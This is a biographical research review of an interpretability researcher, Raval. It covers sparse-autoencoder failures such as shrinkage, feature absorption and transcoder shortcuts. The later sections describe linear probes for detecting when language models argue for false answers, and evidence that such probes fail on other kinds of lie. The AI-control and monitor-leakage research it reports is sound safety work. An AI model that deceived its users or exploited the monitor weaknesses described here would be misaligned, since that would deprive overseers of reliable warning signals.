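Raval's work with Google included research on failures of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The résumé says Raval developed the research direction and first analyses on "novel SAE phenomena like shrinkage and feature splitting", but it lists no paper on either. Neither phenomenon was entirely new, and Anthropic researchers had described feature splitting in 2023.

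Shrinkage follows from the loss. Suppose a concept has a true strength of a, and the autoencoder gives its feature the value f. If no other feature is active, the loss is

(a − f)² + λf

At the minimum, a small change in f makes no difference, so the derivative is zero:

−2(a − f) + λ = 0, which gives f = a − λ/2

For the text about cats, a = 2. If λ = 0.4, the loss is lowest at f = 1.8, where it is 0.04 + 0.72 = 0.76. At the correct value of 2, the loss is 0.8. Training therefore leads to the wrong value, and more data won't correct it.

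Every active feature loses the same amount, here 0.2, so weak features lose the largest share of their strength. A feature of strength 2 loses a tenth, one of strength 0.4 loses half, and one of strength 0.2 or less disappears. A subtle sign of trouble in a model would therefore be easier to lose than an obvious one. Cui, Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for the general case in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. Their theory predicts that standard sparse autoencoders usually fail to recover the true features because some shrink and others vanish.

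Newer designs limit the number of active features in other ways. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) describes two, JumpReLU and TopK. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero, but it needs an additional penalty that researchers must balance carefully. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest values and drops the rest. This removes the reason for shrinkage, but researchers have to choose the number, and a simple sentence may need fewer features than a complicated one.

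Feature splitting happens when researchers increase the number of features an autoencoder can learn. A small autoencoder might have one feature for "math". A larger one trained on the same activations might have separate features for "algebra" and "geometry", and a still larger one might divide algebra again. None of these lists is obviously the right one, which is a problem for anyone hoping to find a model's basic units, because the units they find depend on the autoencoder's size.

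A more harmful version occurs when the "math" feature remains but no longer responds to algebra. In *A Is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2025) call this feature absorption. They tested many autoencoders on identifying a word's first letter, where the right answer is always known, and found features that seemed to have one clear meaning but did not respond in some cases where they should.

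The sparsity penalty explains why this can happen. Suppose a text about algebra contains a general math concept and a specific algebra concept, each with strength 1, in perpendicular directions. Two separate features would incur a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between them can represent the same activation with a strength of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The penalty therefore favors an "algebra" feature that includes the math concept, which leaves the "math" feature inactive on this text. Someone who relied on the "math" feature to find every mathematical text would miss the ones about algebra.

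### Do the features mean anything?

Raval covered these problems in another explorable, *Why SAEs Fail (and Why CLTs Might Too)*, dated May 2025. According to its description, it discusses sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the features of cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), and "where both approaches break down". Later evidence is stronger for the failure of SAEs than for that of CLTs.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of sparse autoencoders. The researchers generated artificial activations, each with 100 numbers, from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four autoencoder designs on these activations, giving each the correct number of features and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs reproduced 71% of the variation in the activations.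 Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, almost all of them the most common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. In an easier version where all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while one of the other designs recovered three of the 3,200.

Nobody knows the true features of real language models, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normal autoencoders with versions that had random parts. In one test, a language model predicted from a feature's label which texts would activate the feature. It was right 87% of the time for the partly random version and 90% for the normal one. The partly random version scored 0.69 at detecting a concept from single features, and the normal one scored 0.72. At changing one fact in the model while leaving others alone, they scored 0.73 and 0.72 respectively.

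These results are less damning than they look, because the strongest random version was only partly random and still had considerable room to learn. Its directions started out random, but training could turn each one by up to 37 degrees. In a space of more than 2,000 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given concept, so a turn of 37 degrees can raise its similarity to that concept from about 0 to 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match.

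Sparse autoencoders with completely fixed directions did worse on some tests, scoring 0.57 to 0.62 on changing facts, against 0.72 to 0.74 for normally trained ones. But in at least one setting they matched the normal version at detecting concepts. With tens of thousands of features, a few will fit almost any concept by chance, so a high score on concept detection proves little. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the method itself.

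A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place in a model, while a transcoder is trained to reproduce a layer's computation using features that are easier to follow. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature read from one layer can contribute to the output of every later layer. Researchers connect these features into a diagram of how the model reached an answer.

The diagram may skip steps. For example, a network might take four switches as input, with a first layer that checks whether the switches in each of two pairs differ and a second that checks whether both pairs do. The switches have only 16 possible settings, so a transcoder's first layer could memorize the ones where both pairs differ and write the final answer from there. The transcoder's output would be perfect and its second layer would have no active features, even though the network itself needs its second layer to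 compute the answer. The penalty encourages this because extending an active feature to another layer usually adds less to the penalty than activating a new feature.

It is unclear how often this happens in large models, because nobody has a complete list of the real steps for comparison. A memorized table also becomes impractical as the number of possible inputs grows. Both points support Raval's use of the word "might".

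The strongest argument for continuing to use these tools is that they can suggest concepts nobody thought to look for. A researcher can test each suggestion by changing the feature and watching the output, even if some of the others are wrong. Anthropic has released tools for doing this through an interactive website, where users can annotate and share diagrams. The site serves much the same purpose that Raval had planned for Lumiscope.

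Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* points out that models represent many things along curves, while each feature follows a straight line and so captures only part of a curve. Several features together can still give a usable picture of it. PRISM, a Harvard reading club that compares interpretability in neuroscience and machine learning, scheduled a talk for May 2026 on what sparse autoencoders extract. According to the abstract, sparse autoencoders have had widespread success, but what they extract is still an open question.

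## Safety research with mentored teams and present position, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 Raval began leading and advising small teams on AI safety research. The main result concerns deception, specifically whether a linear probe can detect from a model's activations when the model is arguing for something false.

The work began at the tenth AI Safety Camp, which ran team research projects from January to April 2025. Raval led a team with Gerard Boxo, Ryan Socha and Daniel Yoo. Their original subject was AI control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is working against its users. Experiments in that field need a lot of infrastructure, according to AI Safety Camp, so the team started with the smaller problem of detecting deception. They spent about six weeks on it before a workshop deadline in mid-February.

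Raval was also on a ten-person team, led by Kola Ayonrinde, that studied the features models learn. Its American members mostly worked on their own projects. Jake Ward, for example, used synthetic data to find out when sparse autoencoders recover the true features, a problem Korznikov and colleagues also studied in 2026. The camp's summary does not describe Raval's part.

### Arguments for wrong answers

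In *Caught in the Act* (August 2025), Boxo, Yoo and colleagues compare the tool they envision to a car's "check engine" light. The paper lists all four team members as equal contributors.

To train a probe, the team needed examples of deceptive and honest text from the same model. They made these examples from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, using subjects such as business ethics, nutrition and US foreign policy. They reduced the options to a right and a wrong answer, then had the model write a persuasive argument for each, counting an argument for the wrong answer as deceptive. One question was about the meaning of "strategic alliance". The right answer was an agreement committing firms to exchange resources to produce goods or services, and the wrong one was an agreement to share knowledge.

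The instructions were the same for both answers. They allowed the model to put persuasiveness ahead of accuracy and told it not to mention the other option. Using the same instructions was sensible, because a probe could otherwise have succeeded by detecting an instruction to lie. But arguing for the wrong answer is deceptive only if the model can identify the right one. Small models can identify fewer right answers, which may explain some of their poor results below.

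The team tested four Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It also tested two DeepSeek models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that had been adapted to reason at length before answering. The abstract also mentions Llama models, but the methods section lists only these six and describes them all as part of the Qwen 2.5 family, so the results may not hold for other families.

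For each argument, the team recorded the activations at the last position in the text, because combining several positions made the probe less accurate. They used logistic regression, a type of linear probe that converts its score s into a probability:

probability of deception = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a score of 2 gives 88%.

Accuracy rose with model size. According to the abstract, the smallest models performed at chance, though a figure caption lists those below 3 billion parameters only as under 70%. The larger non-reasoning models reached 70 to 80%, and the larger DeepSeek model, a reasoning model, reached about 90%. The abstract gives accuracy above 90% for reasoning models in general, but the only other reasoning model in the study was among the smallest models, so the evidence for their advantage comes from a single model.

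Probes on early layers did little better than guessing. Accuracy peaked about two-thirds of the way through the model and fell slightly after that. This pattern makes sense if a model has to process the meaning of an argument's claim before it can represent whether the claim is true.

The team also asked GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to judge the arguments. GPT-4o was usually 10 to 20 points more accurate than GPT-4o-mini. Boxo and colleagues call the probes "competitive" with such judges, particularly for larger models. The judges saw the question and the options, so they could do well by answering the question correctly themselves, but they had no training examples of this exact task, and the probes did. A probe would be most useful where only the model has the relevant information, for example about its own hidden actions, and exam questions can't test that.

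### What a hundred directions mean

The larger models seemed to represent deception in many directions. The team found these with iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly erases what a probe has learned to use and trains a new probe on what is left.

If an activation is (3, 4) and the probe's direction is (1, 0), the activation's score along that direction is 3. Subtracting 3 × (1, 0) leaves (0, 4), which contains no information about the first number.

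This is the calculation that Raval's map-steering method uses to suppress a concept completely. Here the team applied it to every activation and trained a second probe. If the new probe still did better than guessing, they removed its direction too, and repeated the process until the probes failed. This took about 20 rounds for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 for the larger DeepSeek model and the largest Qwen model.

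The experiment used data with only one kind of deception, arguing for a wrong answer on request, so it can't show that large models have a hundred kinds.

A single kind of deception can easily take several rounds to erase. For example, arguing for a wrong answer might raise both numbers in a two-number activation by 2. If the first number is otherwise steady and the second varies a lot with the topic, the probe relies almost entirely on the first, so its direction is close to (1, 0). After the team removes that direction, the second number is still 2 higher on average for deceptive arguments. Another probe can find this difference, though less reliably, and the count rises to two. Real activations have thousands of numbers, so many more rounds are possible.

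The count also depends on the method of erasure, so the same activations could give a count of one or a hundred. *LEACE* (2023) describes a way to remove a concept in one step, by making the smallest change to the activations that leaves them uncorrelated with it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that, for a two-way label such as deceptive or honest, this method removes at most one direction once the data is rescaled to vary equally in every direction.

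A better reading is that the larger models store the same information in many places. That could help a monitor, which could still read other directions if one changed. The team used the procedure partly to check that their probes were detecting deception and not something that merely accompanies it. The result doesn't settle this, because vaguer wording in false arguments could also be encoded in many directions and pass the check.

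Their other check, saliency analysis, is better suited to finding out whether the probe depends on vague wording. It traces the probe's score back to the words in the argument and colors them red if they raise the score and blue if they lower it. If the probe did depend on vague wording, the same few phrases would show up red in argument after argument.

### Other kinds of lie

The main limitation, which Boxo and colleagues acknowledge, is that they told the models to argue for wrong answers, and a debater assigned the weaker side isn't lying in the ordinary sense. They add that models arguably lack the consistency needed for intentions, and that the dataset is far from real-world deception. Raval also worked on a paper about information leakage in the evaluation of monitors. Such leakage can let a monitor score well by picking up clues in the test itself.

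In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (July 2026), Moustafa, Feser and Mai tested whether such probes work on lies they were not trained to detect. They trained probes on 1,000 examples from a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four other kinds of lie told by a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral. They probed one layer a fifth of the way through the model and another two-thirds of the way through, choosing the second because of the pattern in *Caught in the Act*.

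The table gives the results for logistic regression. Each number is the chance that the probe ranks a random lie as more deceptive than a random honest answer, so guessing would score 0.5. The last column is for a probe trained and tested on the same kind of lie.

| Kind of lie | One-fifth depth | Two-thirds depth | Trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
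| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The last column shows that the model's activations contain usable information about every kind of lie. These probes had some advantage, because they used activations recorded after a follow-up question asking whether the answer had been deceptive, but the gap is still large. A probe trained on one kind of lie may be almost useless for another, and reading the layer at two-thirds depth made detection much worse in one case.

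In the bottom row, the probe scored 0.13, which means it ranked the honest answer as more deceptive 87% of the time. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents a direct fabrication in the opposite way from a false denial of dangerous knowledge. A simpler possibility is that the false denials resemble ordinary, cautious refusals, and the probe reacts to the hazardous material in the honest answers. Testing the probe on models that truthfully deny such knowledge would help distinguish the two explanations.

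Training on a mixture of all three kinds of lie was never the best option. Sparse autoencoder features, tested on a Gemma model, did about as well as the raw activations. Moustafa and colleagues also found that nullspace projection barely changed the scores on the Mistral model, which is consistent with the information being stored in many places. They used only two depths and did no significance tests, so the small differences mean little. They trained their own probes rather than testing the ones from *Caught in the Act*. But the failures are large enough to cast doubt on any single warning signal for deception.

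Raval's team had itself begun to study kinds of deception. In the two months after the workshop deadline, they read the reasoning models' chains of thought to characterize the deception in them, compared several types of probe, and tried steering with deception features. They also started building a new AI control experiment and won computing time from a pilot program for interpretability research. AI Safety Camp gives no results for this later work.

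### Experts and extreme values

Raval had a smaller role in a project on mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that saves computation by picking only a few of them for each word. In *MoE Lens*, Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeekMoE, whose router picks six of 64 experts at each layer. The work first appeared at a workshop in 2025. Four other researchers contributed equally, and Raval lists their role as advisory.

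The team first counted how often the router sent words from different subjects to each expert. For any given subject, a few experts handled far more than 6/64 (about 9.4%) of the words, the share each would get if the router spread the work evenly, and most did little. The team then decoded the output of individual experts partway through the model, using the step that normally turns the final layer into a prediction of the next word. The expert with the largest weight usually gave about the same prediction as all six together.

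Using one expert instead of six raised perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, by only 5%. This is like choosing among 21 equally likely words instead of 20. The activations were also very similar in both cases. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular, reached 0.95 in some layers.

The second number is less impressive than it looks because the team added each expert's output to the residual stream, the running total that the model carries from layer to layer, before comparing the activations. Suppose the running total is (10, 0), one expert adds (0, 2) and all six together add (2, 0). The two additions have a cosine similarity of 0, but the new totals, (10, 2) and (12, 0), have a cosine similarity of 0.98. The perplexity result is better evidence that the other five experts add little,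 because it measures the model's predictions directly. If that result holds for other models, developers could remove many experts and save memory as well as computation.

In June 2025 Raval presented *Massive Activations in Language Reasoning Models: What Are They Good For?* at a Kempner Institute symposium on neuroscience and AI. Raval lists it as a talk, but it was probably a poster. The institute's *Poster Reception* (2025) lists it as poster 43 of 60, and the institute's account of the talks does not include Raval among the speakers.

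Massive activations are a handful of values inside a language model that can be 100,000 times larger than the others. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues found that these values stay almost the same whatever the input, and that models need them as a kind of fixed offset. They also found that the values cause attention, the mechanism that selects which words to draw information from, to concentrate on the words where the values occur. *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks* disputes how closely the values and this concentration of attention are connected, arguing that they appear together largely because of the design of modern language models and that they serve related but distinct functions.

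These values matter to anyone who analyzes activations geometrically. Two activation vectors that share one enormous value point in nearly the same direction, whatever else they contain, so their cosine similarity is close to 1. Raval's title concerns what such values do in models that reason at length, but no paper answering that question seems to have followed.

### Degree and current position

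Raval continued mentoring after the camp. According to the résumé, Raval has led projects as a research mentor or manager with AI Safety Camp, ML4Good and the AI Safety India Initiative since 2025. The résumé attributes several publications to this work but does not name them. In summer 2025 AI Safety India planned *Fundamentals of Safe AI*, a free ten-week online course for beginners, with eight weeks of study in small groups and two weeks on a project. It is unclear whether Raval mentored on that course.

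In June 2025, Raval became a Human Frontier Collective Fellow at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers. His résumé describes the fellowship as safety and alignment research in collaboration with industry, but lists no project or publication from it.

Raval expected to finish the doctorate in December 2025. Harvard University's *Harvard PhD Theses in Physics, 2001-* lists the dissertation under 2026, without a month, and names Wattenberg as adviser. The dissertation's title, *Methods for Transparency and Control in Embedding Visualizations*, is narrower than the subject on the résumé and suggests that the thesis is mainly about maps of data, not language models.

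Most of the other theses on the list are about subjects such as cold atoms, quantum materials and particle physics, but several recent ones are about machine learning, including Alex Atanasov's 2025 thesis on scaling in statistical learning. Raval's move away from traditional physics was therefore uncommon in the department, though not unique.

In May 2026 Raval's website listed the doctoral post, the Google collaboration and the Scale AI fellowship as ongoing. Any of the three may have ended earlier, because the site also gave Hypertrix, from 2024, as the latest paper, although Raval's CHI paper had come out in April. Raval does not appear to have announced a new position by December 2026.
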